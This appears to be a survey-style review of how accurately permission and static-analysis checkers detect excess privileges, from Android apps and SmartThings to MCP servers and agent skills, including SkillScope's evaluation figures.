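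Most of the mistakes came from confusion over poor documentation. One common error was requesting a permission for work that another app does. If an app opens the phone's own camera app to take a picture, only the camera app needs the camera permission, but 81% of the apps that needlessly requested that permission were taking pictures this way. Similarly, 82% of the apps that needlessly requested Internet access were opening a page in the browser.

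Other developers confused permissions with similar names. Android had one permission for reading the state of the network and another for reading the state of the Wi-Fi connection, and 71% of the apps that needlessly requested the Wi-Fi permission did need the network one. Some developers used a method that needed no permission but requested the permission for another method in the same class. Some copied bad advice. In May 2011, for example, the third Google result for one system message wrongly stated that receiving it required a permission. Some apps also requested permissions left over from testing, such as one for faking the phone's location, or permissions that Android had dropped in 2008.

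A few developers may have requested unneeded permissions on purpose. Android did not automatically install an update that requested more permissions than the previous version, which gave developers a reason to request them early.

These checks count a permission as needed if the code uses it, whatever the purpose. Vidas, Christin and Cranor (2011) say this explicitly in *Curbing Android Permission Creep* about their own checker, which took its map from the documentation. They give the example of a battery monitor that requests the user's location. If its code reads the location, the request is legitimate by their definition, though they doubt that a battery monitor should do so. Stowaway would also pass the app, because both checkers look only for permissions that an app has no way of using.

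### Permission gaps and later maps

Bartel, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Automatically Securing Permission-Based Software by Reducing the Attack Surface*, approached the same problem with static analysis throughout. They call the unneeded permissions in a manifest the "permission gap" and compute it with a table M that has a row for each Android method and a column for each permission. An entry is 1 if the method requires the permission. A second list, AV, has a 1 for each method the app calls. The permissions the app needs are then

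IP = AV × M

with "and" in place of multiplication and "or" in place of addition. Suppose there are four methods. The first two require permission p1, the third requires nothing and the fourth requires p2. An app that calls the first three has AV = (1, 1, 1, 0), so IP contains p1 alone. If its manifest lists p1 and p2, the gap is p2. An advantage of this arrangement is that the slow part, working out M, has to happen only once for each version of Android.

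Bartel and colleagues excluded every app that used reflection or loaded code at run time, which ruled out 1,378 of the 2,057 apps they had collected from the official market. Of the 679 left, 124 (18%) declared permissions they did not use, and about two-thirds of those had only one extra permission. The researchers checked a sample by running the apps without the extra permissions.

The 18% rate is well below Stowaway's rate of about a third, but the two are hard to compare because the apps were different and the static map left out permissions that Android checks outside its Java code. Those include the camera and external storage, both among the ten permissions that Stowaway most often reported as unneeded.

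*Static Analysis for Extracting Permission Checks of a Large Scale Framework* (Bartel, Klein and colleagues, 2014) compares two permission maps for 671 methods of Android 2.2: its own, built by static analysis, and Stowaway's, built by testing. The maps agreed on 552 methods (82%). For the other 119, static analysis found at least one additional permission. Some of these were real requirements that testing had missed. For example, one method requires permission to read the phone's state only if it is passed the voicemail number, which Stowaway's tests had not tried. Others came from code that is irrelevant in practice, such as debugging code.

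A checker wrongly flags permissions the app needs when its map lacks a real requirement, and misses unneeded permissions when the map contains a spurious one. Stowaway's tested map therefore tends to cause false alarms, while a static map tends to make the checker miss unneeded permissions.

Bartel and colleagues suggest using both static analysis and testing to get a lower and an upper bound on the gap. Their 2012 technical report, *Automatically Securing Permission-Based Software by Reducing the Attack Surface*, said that an app's permission list is exact when the two methods agree. The 2014 version calls agreement only a strong suggestion that the list is exact, because testing can miss a requirement that the static model of Android also omits.

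Later work supports this caution. In *Bringing Balance to the Force*, Dawoud and Bugiel (2021) returned to dynamic testing, using a program called Dynamo to check Arcade, a static map from 2018 that they considered the most sophisticated available. Of the 951 methods in both maps, Dynamo verified Arcade's entry for 76.1% and found 3.1% incorrect and 10.6% incomplete. Dynamo also mapped 343 methods that Arcade lacked, but it lacked 247 that Arcade included. Dawoud and Bugiel also criticise Stowaway's map for recording only the first permission that a method checks, although Felt and colleagues ran some tests for methods that require several. Android's documentation had improved since 2011 but was still incomplete for 66 of the 439 methods they examined.

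These maps also go out of date. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) lists seven published between 2011 and 2018. Other researchers could still obtain the data for only three, which did not include Stowaway's and covered no Android version later than 7.1. The corrections apply to Stowaway's map, not to the 42 warnings, so the 93% still relies on the original review.

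### Smart-home apps that could not avoid excess

When Stowaway warned Android developers about an unneeded permission, they could usually fix the problem by deleting a line from the manifest. Developers on Samsung's SmartThings platform, which connects locks, lamps and sensors to small apps, often couldn't do this because their apps had no line requesting the unneeded permission.

Fernandes, Jung and Prakash analysed 499 SmartThings apps in *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (2016). Apps on this platform request capabilities, each of which bundles several commands with the right to read a device's status. For example, an app that locks the door automatically needs only the lock command, but the lock capability also gives it the unlock command, which would be useful to a burglar. Because of this bundling, at least 276 of the apps (55%) had access to commands or status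 readings they didn't use.

The second, worse problem was that an app received every capability of any device a user chose for it, including capabilities it had not requested. For example, a battery monitor connected to a door lock could also unlock the door and set new entry codes. At least 213 apps (43%) gained unneeded capabilities this way. This is a lower bound because the researchers assumed that households owned the devices with the fewest capabilities.

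A checker like Stowaway, which subtracts what the code uses from what the app requests, would not flag the battery monitor, because the app uses the one capability it requests. To find the excess, the checker must subtract what the code uses from what the platform grants. Conversely, 68 apps used commands from capabilities they had never requested. One app that slowly brightened the lights to wake people also changed the lights' colour if the lamps allowed it. A platform that granted only requested capabilities would break such apps until their developers added the missing requests.

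Fernandes and colleagues could not test the platform as Felt had tested Android, because it ran on Samsung's servers. They found that Samsung's system would return the complete list of commands for any capability. There were 93 commands in total, and the documentation covered 66 of them. They then searched each app's source code for those command names.

This search had trouble with apps that choose a command at run time. It marked 26 such apps for manual review, and only two were over-privileged. The reported false-positive rate of 4.8% is the other 24 divided by all 499 apps, so it is a different quantity from Stowaway's 7%. As a share of the apps flagged for coarse capabilities, the 24 errors would be roughly 8% or 9%.

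In 20 of the 26 apps, a remote program sent the name of a command as text, and the app ran whatever command it received. This is presumably why most of them passed the manual review, since an app that will run any command uses, in a sense, all of them. It also made such apps dangerous. Fernandes and colleagues attacked a similar app, which offered its users only locking and unlocking, by sending it the command that sets an entry code. The app ran the command, which gave them a working code for the door.

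### Which of these conditions hold for agents

An agent resembles those 20 apps more than it resembles the typical phone app, because it carries out operations named by text from outside the program. Stowaway found calls it could not resolve in only 12% of apps, but all of an agent's tool calls are of this kind because the model names them. A static check of the agent's own code therefore cannot determine which permissions it needs.

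| Condition behind Stowaway's precision | Does it hold for agents? |
|---|---|
| A single file lists the permissions | Partly. Configuration files show which credentials an agent has, but often not what they permit |
| Researchers can find out which permission each operation requires | Often, if the service has documented scopes or allows testing |
| Code fixes the operations | For most individual tools, but not for the agent's choice among them |
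| Shell commands and web pages are marginal | No, for agents that have a shell or a browser |
| Need means that the code uses the permission | For a tool's credential, but not for the agent's purpose |

Agent checkers may have an easier time than Felt did in mapping operations to the permissions they need. Google and Microsoft publish the scopes for thousands of operations, whereas Android documented permissions for 78 methods. The record of Android's documentation is a good reason not to trust such lists completely, but Stowaway's confirmation test would work here too. Using a test account, a developer can call an operation with and without a scope and see whether the service refuses. This doesn't require access to the service's code. API keys are harder to check because they come with no such list.

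The third condition holds for a tool like the support agent's order_read, which runs one fixed query, so the method of Bartel and colleagues applies almost unchanged. The gap is the database account's two unused rights, to change orders and to export customer records. A checker that compares a tool's code with its credential could plausibly reach a precision like Stowaway's if the code is available and the tool's arguments can't alter the query. It could not determine whether the agent should have order_read at all, because that depends on the agent's purpose, which Stowaway's analysis did not need to cover.

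Shell commands caused two of Stowaway's three false alarms, but phone apps used them rarely enough that the researchers could patch its permission map. A patch won't work for an agent with a general shell tool, because the model writes the commands during the session.

The causes of excess permissions probably differ too. Android developers mostly misunderstood which permission they needed, and a checker that matched permissions to functions more accurately than the documentation could correct them. People who give an agent access to a whole mail account to save time often know that the job requires less. Other cases, such as Gmail's combined scope for drafting and sending, resemble the bundled permissions on SmartThings. In both cases, the administrator already has the kind of information that Stowaway supplied.

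If excessive permissions are more common among agents than among phone apps, a precision close to Stowaway's would also be weaker evidence that a checker works well. When 90% of permissions are excessive, a checker that simply flags every permission has a precision of 90%.

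## How precise is static analysis of ordinary software, and what happens to its false alarms?

Stowaway checked whether an app's code could use a given permission at all, which is fairly easy to determine. Most static analysers look for bugs or data leaks, which depend on the values a program handles as it runs, and they are wrong far more often. Checkers that analyse the source code of an agent's tools use the same techniques, so they probably make the same kinds of mistake.

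### Why an analyser cannot always be right

No analyser can determine, for every program, whether it will ever do a particular thing, such as send an email. For any program P that sends no email, we can write a second program that runs P and then sends an email if P finishes. An analyser that could always determine whether the second program sends an email could therefore also determine whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P. The same limit applies to almost any question about what a program does.

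Pauck, Bodden and Wehrheim (2018) explain in *Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?* that an analyser has to approximate what a program can do. If it overestimates, it warns about things that never happen, and if it underestimates, it misses things that do.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, give an example from the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java programs with known answers. In simplified form:

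```java
Map<String, String> box = new HashMap<>();
box.put("a", "hello");         // fixed text
box.put("b", userText);        // text from a stranger
String word = box.get("a");    // always "hello"
Runtime.getRuntime().exec("echo " + word);
```

The last line runs a command on the computer. A stranger who could choose part of that command could add a second command, but that part is always "hello", so the program is safe. Two popular analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, warn about it anyway. They detect that the stranger's text enters the map and that something from the map reaches the command, but they don't distinguish between the map's entries.

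A designer could remove this false alarm by treating everything read from a map as safe, but the analyser would then miss a real vulnerability in a program that fetched "b" instead of "a". Tracking each entry separately would give the right result for both programs, though it would take more computation. But a program can also work out at run time which entry to fetch, and the analyser then has to risk either a false alarm or a missed vulnerability again.

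Xiong and Zhang ran four analysers with their default rules on all 2,740 programs in the benchmark, of which 1,415 are vulnerable.

| Analyser | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 97.0% | 68.2% | 60.3% |
| Semgrep | 90.4% | 74.8% | 56.3% |
| SonarQube | 95.6% | 94.6% | 51.9% |
| Joern | 8.2% | 7.2% | 54.7% |

SonarQube flags nearly every program and Joern flags almost none, but neither separates vulnerable programs from harmless ones much better than chance. Picking programs at random would give a precision of about 52%. Joern's result may reflect its rules more than its method, since its default rule set for Java has only seven detection functions.

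Trusting only warnings that several analysers agree on wouldn't solve the problem. At least 710 of CodeQL's 904 false alarms also came from both Semgrep and SonarQube.

### How researchers establish the right answers

To measure precision, researchers need to know which warnings are correct, and for recall they need to know every real fault, including those that no analyser found. The maker of a test program usually knows both because they planted the faults, but nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real program.

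Pauck and colleagues compared six tools that trace private data through Android apps, such as a phone's serial number sent out in a text message. The usual test set, DroidBench, recorded only the number of leaks in each app, so a tool could get credit for reporting the wrong leak. For at least one app, the recorded number was also wrong. The researchers marked where each expected leak began and ended, then checked whether each tool found it. On the latest version of DroidBench, four of the six tools had F1 scores of about 60%. On earlier versions, no tool matched its published score. FlowDroid fell short by 9%, and the others with published scores fell short by 19% to 25%.

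The researchers also ran the six tools on 30 real apps. These had 841,514 possible pairings of a data source with an exit, too many to check by hand. The tools reported 1,007 leaks in total, and the researchers inspected the 26 that more than one tool had reported. They confirmed 22. FlowDroid had reported all 22 and none of the four false ones. However, the other 981 reports went unchecked, and the comparison left out any leak that every tool missed, so the result doesn't establish FlowDroid's precision or recall on real apps.

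Another approach starts with bugs that developers have already found and fixed. In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), Habib and Pradel collected 594 such bugs from 15 Java projects and checked how many three popular bug finders would detect. They argued that researchers had paid much more attention to false alarms than to missed bugs.

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner ran five free analysers and one commercial one on 27 open-source C projects, which totalled about 1.15 million lines of code and contained 192 publicly reported vulnerabilities. They counted a vulnerability as found if the analyser flagged at least one affected function for any reason. By this generous standard, the commercial analyser, which did best, missed 47% of the vulnerabilities. It missed 80% when it had to flag every affected function and name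 the right class of flaw. Combining several analysers reduced these figures to 30% and 69%, but flagged an additional 15% of all functions.

Lipp and colleagues could not measure precision, because a warning that matches no known vulnerability could be a false alarm or an unreported flaw, so they used the share of functions flagged as a rough substitute. Their ranking of the analysers also needs some care, because CodeQL scored zero on the 59 vulnerabilities in one group of programs, which it had not finished analysing after two weeks. With those counted as misses, Flawfinder, which only matches text patterns, found about as many vulnerabilities as the much more sophisticated CodeQL by two of the study's four standards.

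### Why constructed tests give different results

Some analysers detect around 80% of the faults in constructed benchmarks. Infer, one of the analysers in the C study, had averaged 79% across four categories of a widely used benchmark called Juliet. Lipp and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how people make these benchmarks. An injected fault is typically a small change to one instruction, such as reading one place past the end of a list, whereas a real vulnerability can involve several steps. In a function from the Libxml2 library, for example, a calculation of a text's length can overflow on one line and cause a write outside the allocated memory several lines later. Three analysers flagged later lines in the function, but none flagged the line with the calculation.

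Constructed tests are not always easier, though. DroidBench includes cases meant to defeat existing tools, and all six Android tools scored zero in three of its 18 categories, including the one for self-modifying apps. A score on a constructed benchmark depends on which difficulties it includes. NIST (2023) likewise found, in an exercise with both real and injected bugs, that the tools' effectiveness varied considerably with the test cases, the class of bug and its complexity.

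### What developers do with false alarms

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how the Chinese technology company Tencent handles warnings. Tencent's own analyser, BkCheck, scans every code change. A developer reviews each warning, and if they judge it false, a second person checks that decision. Each review takes about 10 minutes, according to interviews with five employees.

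The researchers collected 433 warnings from Tencent's advertising software, of which 328 (76%) were false. They estimate that the share would exceed 90% if they included the records they had to discard, many of which lacked enough code to judge. At 10 minutes a review, the false alarms would have taken about 109 hours, because each needed two reviews, while the 105 real bugs would have taken less than 18. Tencent accepts this because it would rather review false alarms than miss bugs, and because it has made the reviews compulsory.

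When nobody enforces the reviews, they often don't happen. *Trusting the Tool* names false alarms as a main reason why developers ignore or abandon analysers. Other developers keep the analyser but suppress certain warnings. Xiong and Zhang cite evidence that 50.8% of these suppressions no longer suppress anything, because the code has since changed. An obsolete suppression is harmless at first, but it can hide a real vulnerability introduced later. Similarly, an administrator who suppresses a permission warning about `order_read` because its query is fixed might not be warned if a developer later makes the query editable.

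### Using a language model to dismiss warnings

Researchers have recently tried using language models to decide whether a warning is real, based on the warning and the surrounding code. The important measures are the share of false alarms the model removes and the share of real warnings it removes by mistake.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can be high even when a filter discards real bugs. Du and colleagues tested an older machine-learning model that labelled every one of the Tencent warnings false. It was 76% accurate but missed every real bug. Some evaluations include too few real bugs to reveal this failure. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) points out that one earlier study tested its filter on real projects using 43 hand-confirmed warnings, all of them false alarms. Another study had 13 real cases among 749.

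The studies in this table included a reasonable number of real cases. The counts for Xiong and Zhang are calculated from the percentages they report, and their totals vary slightly between setups.

| Study and method | False alarms removed | Real cases lost |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, model with path conditions | 94–98% of 328 | 12–25% of 105 |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java, GPT-5 in OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
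| Xiong and Zhang, Java, DeepSeek Chat in OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| Xiong and Zhang, C and C++, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 |

At Tencent, showing a model the code and asking for a verdict removed only 26% to 52% of the false alarms and lost 16% to 38% of the real bugs. LLM4PFA, the much better method in the table, first uses static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the suspected bug. The model then checks whether they can all hold at once. With four models, this raised precision from 24% to between 83% and 93%, for at most 12 cents a warning. But the company expects to keep at least 90% of real bugs, and LLM4PFA fell short of that with all four models. Du and colleagues suggest that the method could replace one of the two human reviews, which seems reasonable.

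Xiong and Zhang tested OpenHands and SWE-agent, programs that let a model open files and investigate on its own. In the Java test, GPT-5 removed nearly all the false alarms but also dismissed two-thirds of the real vulnerabilities, while DeepSeek Chat dismissed no real vulnerabilities but removed far fewer false alarms. Static analysers face the same trade-off between reducing false alarms and missing real vulnerabilities. The C and C++ result was much better on both counts, and the model could not have memorised the answers because the researchers used code that was fixed after the model was trained. Most of the benefit came from letting the model move between files over several steps. However, each sample had only about 50 warnings.

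How well models identify false alarms also depends on the kind of warning. Deshapriya and colleagues tested three models on four sets of warnings, 704 in total, which they had labelled by hand according to written standards. Many of the warnings were about coding style. The best model's F1 score for identifying false alarms ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 across the sets. In one set, the models correctly judged at least 97 of 105 warnings about missing comments. In another, they correctly judged only 21 to 26 of 45 "Law of Demeter" warnings, about as good as chance. That rule forbids reaching through one object to use another. Having several copies of a model debate, or taking the majority of five answers, mostly didn't help.

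### Letting the analyser make the decision

A single run that triggers a bug is enough to confirm a warning, but dismissing one requires ruling out every possible run, which a plausible explanation from a model doesn't do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an Android sound driver, where a model-based filter and human reviewers had both dismissed a correct warning about code that looked safe. The code rejects any value above 16, then uses the value to control how many items it writes to a list with 16 places. But after the check, it shortens the value from 64 bits to 32. The negative number −(2³² − 17) therefore passes the check, becomes 17, and makes the program write past the end of the list.

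The researchers therefore built EVIDENT, a system that leaves the decision to a rigorous analyser called Frama-C/Eva instead of the model. The model writes a small program that sets up the relevant piece of the driver, and the analyser determines whether the error can occur there. The analyser considers every value an input could take, so it is too slow for a whole driver but can handle a small part of one. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if the analyser rules the error out, and keeps it if the analysis is inconclusive.

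The model could still write a small program that leaves out the bug. In the sound driver, it might limit the input to the normal range of 0 to 16, and the analyser would then correctly find no error in the small program. EVIDENT therefore requires numeric inputs to cover their full range and checks that the small program still reaches the suspected line and doesn't skip steps on the way.

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. Depending on the model, it removed between 78 and 102 of the false alarms and lost none of the bugs. In three other setups where GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it removed more false alarms and was slightly more accurate overall, but lost between 11 and 18 of the bugs. Losing none of 40 bugs is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7%, and a single detector reported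 39 of the 40 bugs.

Newer models outperform all those in these studies and would presumably make fewer mistakes. Their dismissals of alarms would still need checking, because a better model can also write a more convincing explanation for a wrong dismissal.

### Which results apply to permission checks

A checker can read declared permissions without predicting what a program will do, whether by looking up a token's scopes or by having a solver compare two AWS policies. The miss rates that Lipp and colleagues found for C analysers therefore don't apply to this kind of check.

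Those miss rates are relevant when a checker reads a tool's code. Checking whether a caller can alter the query behind the support agent's `order_read` is the same kind of problem as checking whether a stranger's text can reach a command in the Java example, and a checker can either miss a real flaw or raise a false alarm. The answer may be obvious if the code is a few lines around a fixed query, but it probably won't be in a server with many libraries.

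Treating unreachable code as if it might run helps a general bug finder avoid missing bugs, but it could make a permission checker such as Stowaway miss unneeded permissions.

Deciding which permissions an agent needs is closer to judging warnings about the Law of Demeter, where the answer depends on a standard that somebody has to supply and interpret. If a model reviews permission warnings and dismisses those about permissions it considers justified, it may dismiss warnings about real excess along with the false alarms. EVIDENT suggests a safer division of work, at least for permissions with exact policies. The model would draft a reference policy from the agent's stated purpose, and a solver would compare the agent's actual credential with it.

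This arrangement has the same weak point as EVIDENT. If the model drafts an overly generous policy that lets the support agent export customer records, the solver will correctly report no excess. But an administrator can read a short policy before the comparison runs, which is easier than reviewing the model's reasons for dismissing each warning.

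## How accurate are static checkers on agent tools and skills?

Since 2025, researchers have scanned thousands of MCP servers and tens of thousands of skills without running them. Most of these scans identify what the code can do, but not which permissions the agent needs. Few studies have compared a checker's warnings with human judgements about whether permissions are excessive. The most detailed of these studies tested SkillScope, which gets much of its accuracy from running the skills.

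### What the large scans count

Li and colleagues found network operations in 1,438 of 2,562 MCP servers and system operations in 1,237. These counts show how many servers could do damage if something went wrong, but they don't measure how many have more power than they need.

Even when used only to measure capability, the counts are easy to misread. Li and colleagues conclude that less popular servers use dangerous operations more, because servers with 10 or fewer GitHub stars account for 1,837 "API calls", far more than any other group. But the groups add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers in the study, so the figures almost certainly count servers, not calls, and most servers have few stars. The percentages suggest the opposite conclusion, since system operations appear in 45% of servers with up to 10 stars, 68% of those with 101 to 1,000, and 91% of those with 1,001 to 10,000.

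Zhang, Feng and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Privilege Usage in Large Language Model MCP Servers*, counted individual privileged calls in 200 servers drawn at random from the 1,609 open-source servers they had collected. They located the function where each of the 200 servers' 2,923 tools begins and traced the calls to outside code from there. They then had a language model pick out the calls that involve a privilege and checked its answers by hand. The servers averaged 40.74 privileged calls each, or 2.79 per tool.

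One server from AWS raises this average, with more than 400 tools and over 2,000 of the 8,148 calls. Without it, the average would be below 31. About 40% of the calls can only fetch public content from the internet, such as search results, while 11% can run commands or touch local files, 11% can change data on remote services and 7% can manage cloud services.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a tool should ideally make one privileged call, so an average of 2.79 calls suggests that many tools violate least privilege. That standard seems too strict, because a tool that moves a record from one database table to another has to read the record, write it to the new table and delete the original.

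Their findings about credentials are better evidence of excessive permissions. Of the 200 servers, 95 use an API token and 9 use a password, while only 6 use OAuth. Many services accept a single token for every operation they offer, and a password gives access to everything the account can do. The server's code may use only a fraction of this access, as `order_read` does with its database account, and counting the code's calls would not reveal the unused permissions.

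Scans of skills also flag a large share of them. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and SkillsMP, and judged that 70% could do at least one sensitive thing, such as running commands or reading credentials. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, searched 64,324 skills on ClawHub and found evidence of at least one privilege in 85%.

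The two studies report similar figures for running commands (50% and 58%) but not for network access (31% and 57%). They examined different skills and used different methods. Pandey and colleagues had a language model read each skill in full, whereas Xiong and Zhang relied almost entirely on text patterns, including web addresses. A skill that merely links to an online manual could therefore count as having network access.

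### Estimating what the code needs

A checker can better judge which permissions a server needs if it works out which capabilities the server's code requires. *AgentBound* (2025) describes a system in which a language model reads the code and documentation, then picks the required capabilities from a fixed list. To test the system, two researchers wrote their own lists for 48 popular servers, which took each of them eight hours. With 17 capabilities to consider per server, there were 816 yes-or-no decisions, and the model's answers matched the researchers' on 787 of them (96%).

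Many of those decisions were easy, since few servers use a camera or Bluetooth. The 29 disagreements are more informative. The model omitted 23 capabilities that the researchers had included and added 6 that they had not. The reported precision is 0.94 and the recall 0.96, although one would expect recall to be lower, since the model omitted more capabilities than it added.

The researchers also sent generated lists to the developers of 96 servers. About three-quarters did not reply. Of the 21 who gave a verdict, 17 accepted the list and 4 rejected it. One developer pointed out that the server only contacted outside services and did not need to read local files.

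This is probably the closest a static check of agent tools has come to Stowaway's result for Android apps, and it has the same limit. It estimates what a server needs to work as written, but does not determine whether the agent should have that server.

For skills, a checker can also compare the code and instructions with the author's own declaration. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of the 6,061 skills they could check use the allowed-tools field, which lists tools the agent may use without asking. Of these 770, 39% list something that the skill does not appear to need, and 59% leave out something that it can do. (Some do both.)

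An unneeded entry in the list is excessive because it removes a confirmation prompt for no benefit. Omitting a tool misleads anyone who relies on the list, but leaves that tool's prompt in place. On Android, by contrast, an app could not use a permission it had not requested, so developers mostly erred by requesting too many.

Both percentages depend on the researchers' own scanner, which no outside party has evaluated. The declared vocabulary also has no term for reading credentials, so the comparison leaves out one of the capabilities a reviewer would most want to know about.

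### Nine deliberately vulnerable servers

Huang and colleagues tested their keyword-matching program, mcp-sec-audit, on a public collection of nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. Static matching detected risky capabilities in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript servers. A dynamic test then detected all nine by running each server in a sandbox, sending it hostile inputs and recording its files, network connections and system calls.

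The result is weak evidence about static analysis in general. The seven failures occurred because the static part of the program cannot analyse JavaScript. With Python, it detected two out of two, but that is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 16%.

The test included no harmless servers, so we can't calculate a false-positive rate for either method. This is a particular problem for the dynamic test, which gave five of the JavaScript servers the same risk score of 60.7 even though their flaws ranged from a deceptive name to outdated packages. The monitor was probably detecting something all five do, perhaps when they start, in which case a harmless JavaScript server might also have scored 60.7.

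Huang and colleagues also ran the program on 491 samples, again all attacks, from a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions. It flagged 367 (75%). They report that it detected 100% of the samples with explicit signs of a capability, but the program looks for exactly those signs, so this result mostly shows that it applies its own rules.

### How SkillScope identifies an excessive action

Wu and colleagues tested SkillScope on harmless skills as well as over-privileged ones, which allows a much fuller assessment. Their formal definition of excess applies to an action a and a user's request p:

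Excessive(a, p) = not Auth(a, p) or Unnec(a, p)

Unnec(a, p) = CorePres(a, p) and GoalSat(a, p)

Auth is true if the request authorizes the action, including the data it uses, where it sends that data and its side effects. Unnec is true if, without the action, the skill would still carry out the core steps the request calls for (CorePres) and the result would still meet the user's goal (GoalSat), even if the output is worded differently. Only certain kinds of action count, such as reading sensitive data, sending data elsewhere, running commands and making lasting changes.

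Because of the "or" in the first line, an action can be necessary and still excessive. Suppose a user asks when a parcel will arrive, and a skill searches the user's mailbox for a message from the courier. The task would fail without the search, but the search is excessive if the request did not authorise reading the user's mail.

SkillScope's definition covers only actions that a skill takes during a task, so it excludes unused permissions, however dangerous. The support agent's right to export customer records would not count unless a skill used it. SkillScope's results are therefore narrower than a comparison of an agent's effective authority with what it needs, and a skill that passes may still run inside an agent with far too much access.

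SkillScope first turns a skill into a graph. Each action becomes a node that records whether it comes from the instructions or the code, what operation it performs and on what object. For example, an instruction to sync a report to some address becomes ⟨instruction, send, report⟩. Other nodes hold conditions, and links between nodes show the order of steps, the flow of data and where the instructions call a script. A parser extracts the actions in scripts, while rules and a language model extract those in the written instructions. The parts of the graph had F1 scores of 93% to 98% when compared with graphs that people had checked by hand.

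In the next stage, which is also static, a language model compares each action with the skill's description and with the steps before and after it. The model sets aside actions that clearly fit the skill's purpose and keeps the rest as candidates, including those that are over-privileged only for some requests. In the 200 test skills, 289 of the 2,113 actions were over-privileged. The stage kept 281 of these and 129 that were not over-privileged, for a recall of 97.23% and a precision of 68.54%. With three other language models, recall ranged from 85% to 99% and precision from 55% to 64%.

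To decide which of these candidates are really excessive, SkillScope finds the paths through the graph that reach each one and has a language model write a matching user request. If the task requires files, SkillScope makes simple ones, such as a toy code repository. It then runs the skill twice in a sandbox, first unchanged and then with the action removed or disabled. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did what the user wanted.

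A suitable request for deep-work, the skill that charts work sessions, would be to show the last seven days. The user still gets the chart without the step that sends the report to Telegram, so that step was unnecessary.

### Results on 200 labelled skills

The test set contained 100 skills with at least one over-privileged action and 100 without. Two people examined each skill independently, and a third reviewed any disagreement they could not settle. The table compares SkillScope with six other tools and with a variant of SkillScope that replaces the test runs with a static judgement. Because each group has 100 skills, the first two columns are also the recall and the false-positive rate in percent.

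| Method | Over-privileged skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScope | 95 | 6 | 94.06% |
| SkillScope, static judge | 82 | 25 | 76.64% |
| MalSkills | 86 | 12 | 87.76% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 81 | 26 | 75.70% |
| Caterpillar | 62 | 41 | 60.19% |
| Skill-Sec-Scan | 45 | 37 | 54.88% |
| MASB | 19 | 28 | 40.43% |
| Nova-Proximity | 14 | 32 | 30.43% |

The first two rows are the best available evidence on how much accuracy a static check for excess permissions loses by not running the skill. Both methods used the same graph and the same language model, GPT-5.1, but the static judge did not have the results of running the skill without the action. It raised about four times as many false alarms and missed 18 over-privileged skills, compared with 5 for the other method.

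This comparison somewhat favours the test runs, because the people who labelled the skills also decided whether an action was necessary by comparing runs with and without it. That is a sensible way to apply the definition, but it means SkillScope and the labels use the same kind of evidence. Labellers who judged the skills by their stated purpose might have agreed with the static judge more often.

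Two further variants tested by Wu and colleagues help explain where the accuracy comes from. When they kept the test runs but wrote the user requests from the skill's description alone, false alarms rose only from 6 to 9, but misses rose from 5 to 24, because runs often never reach a particular action without a request that leads to it. When they had the model read the raw files instead of using the graph, there were 25 false alarms and 27 misses.

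Most of the six other tools look for malicious skills, so their scores here are weak evidence of how well they do that job. A well-meaning author can write a skill that collects far more data than a task requires, and a malware detector would be right not to flag it. MASB and Nova-Proximity flagged harmless skills more often than over-privileged ones, which is worse than picking skills at random. MalSkills did surprisingly well for a tool designed to detect malicious skills, beating SkillScope's static variant on both measures. This may be because many of the over-privileged skills in the sample were fairly blatant, as deep-work is.

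A newer language model would probably improve the static judge. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports results for one skill scanner run with different models on a benchmark of 5,520 cases. The best models had F1 scores above 0.98 on a lenient measure, and the models differed most in their false-positive rates. But that benchmark tests for security threats, where the answer depends less on what the user asked for.

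### What the test implies for public skills

Wu and colleagues then ran SkillScope on 68,312 public skills, again from ClawHub and SkillsMP. It found possible over-privilege in 8,328 and confirmed it in 6,590, or 9.6% of all the skills. Pandey and colleagues, whose static stage used a different scanner, reported authority expanding beyond the task in 776 of their 6,309 skills (12%). The two percentages are similar, but the studies define the problem differently, and Pandey and colleagues have no measured false-positive rate.

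Most of the excess privilege that SkillScope confirmed is in the skills' written instructions. Only 1,498 of the 6,590 skills had an over-privileged action in their code, so a scanner that checks only scripts would miss at least 77% of the 6,590.

In the test, half the skills were over-privileged. If the share among public skills is 9.6%, the same error rates produce a much lower precision. For the static variant, with a recall of 82% and a false-positive rate of 25%:

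precision = (0.82 × 0.096) / (0.82 × 0.096 + 0.25 × 0.904) ≈ 0.26

In a collection of 1,000 skills, 96 would be over-privileged and 904 harmless.

| | Static variant | Full SkillScope |
|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged skills flagged, of 96 | 79 | 91 |
| Harmless skills flagged, of 904 | 226 | 54 |
| Precision | 26% | 63% |

About three-quarters of the static variant's warnings were correct in the test. Here, about three-quarters would be wrong.

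The 63% precision for the full system is, if anything, too high, because the 9.6% counts every skill SkillScope flagged, including false alarms. With 95% recall and a 6% false-positive rate, SkillScope would flag 9.6% of skills if only about 4% were really over-privileged, and its precision would be about 40%.

The results for public skills look much better. Wu and colleagues reviewed a sample of 300 confirmed skills by hand and judged that 94% were valid, after adjusting for having oversampled skills with code. The range is 91% to 97%, allowing for sampling error.

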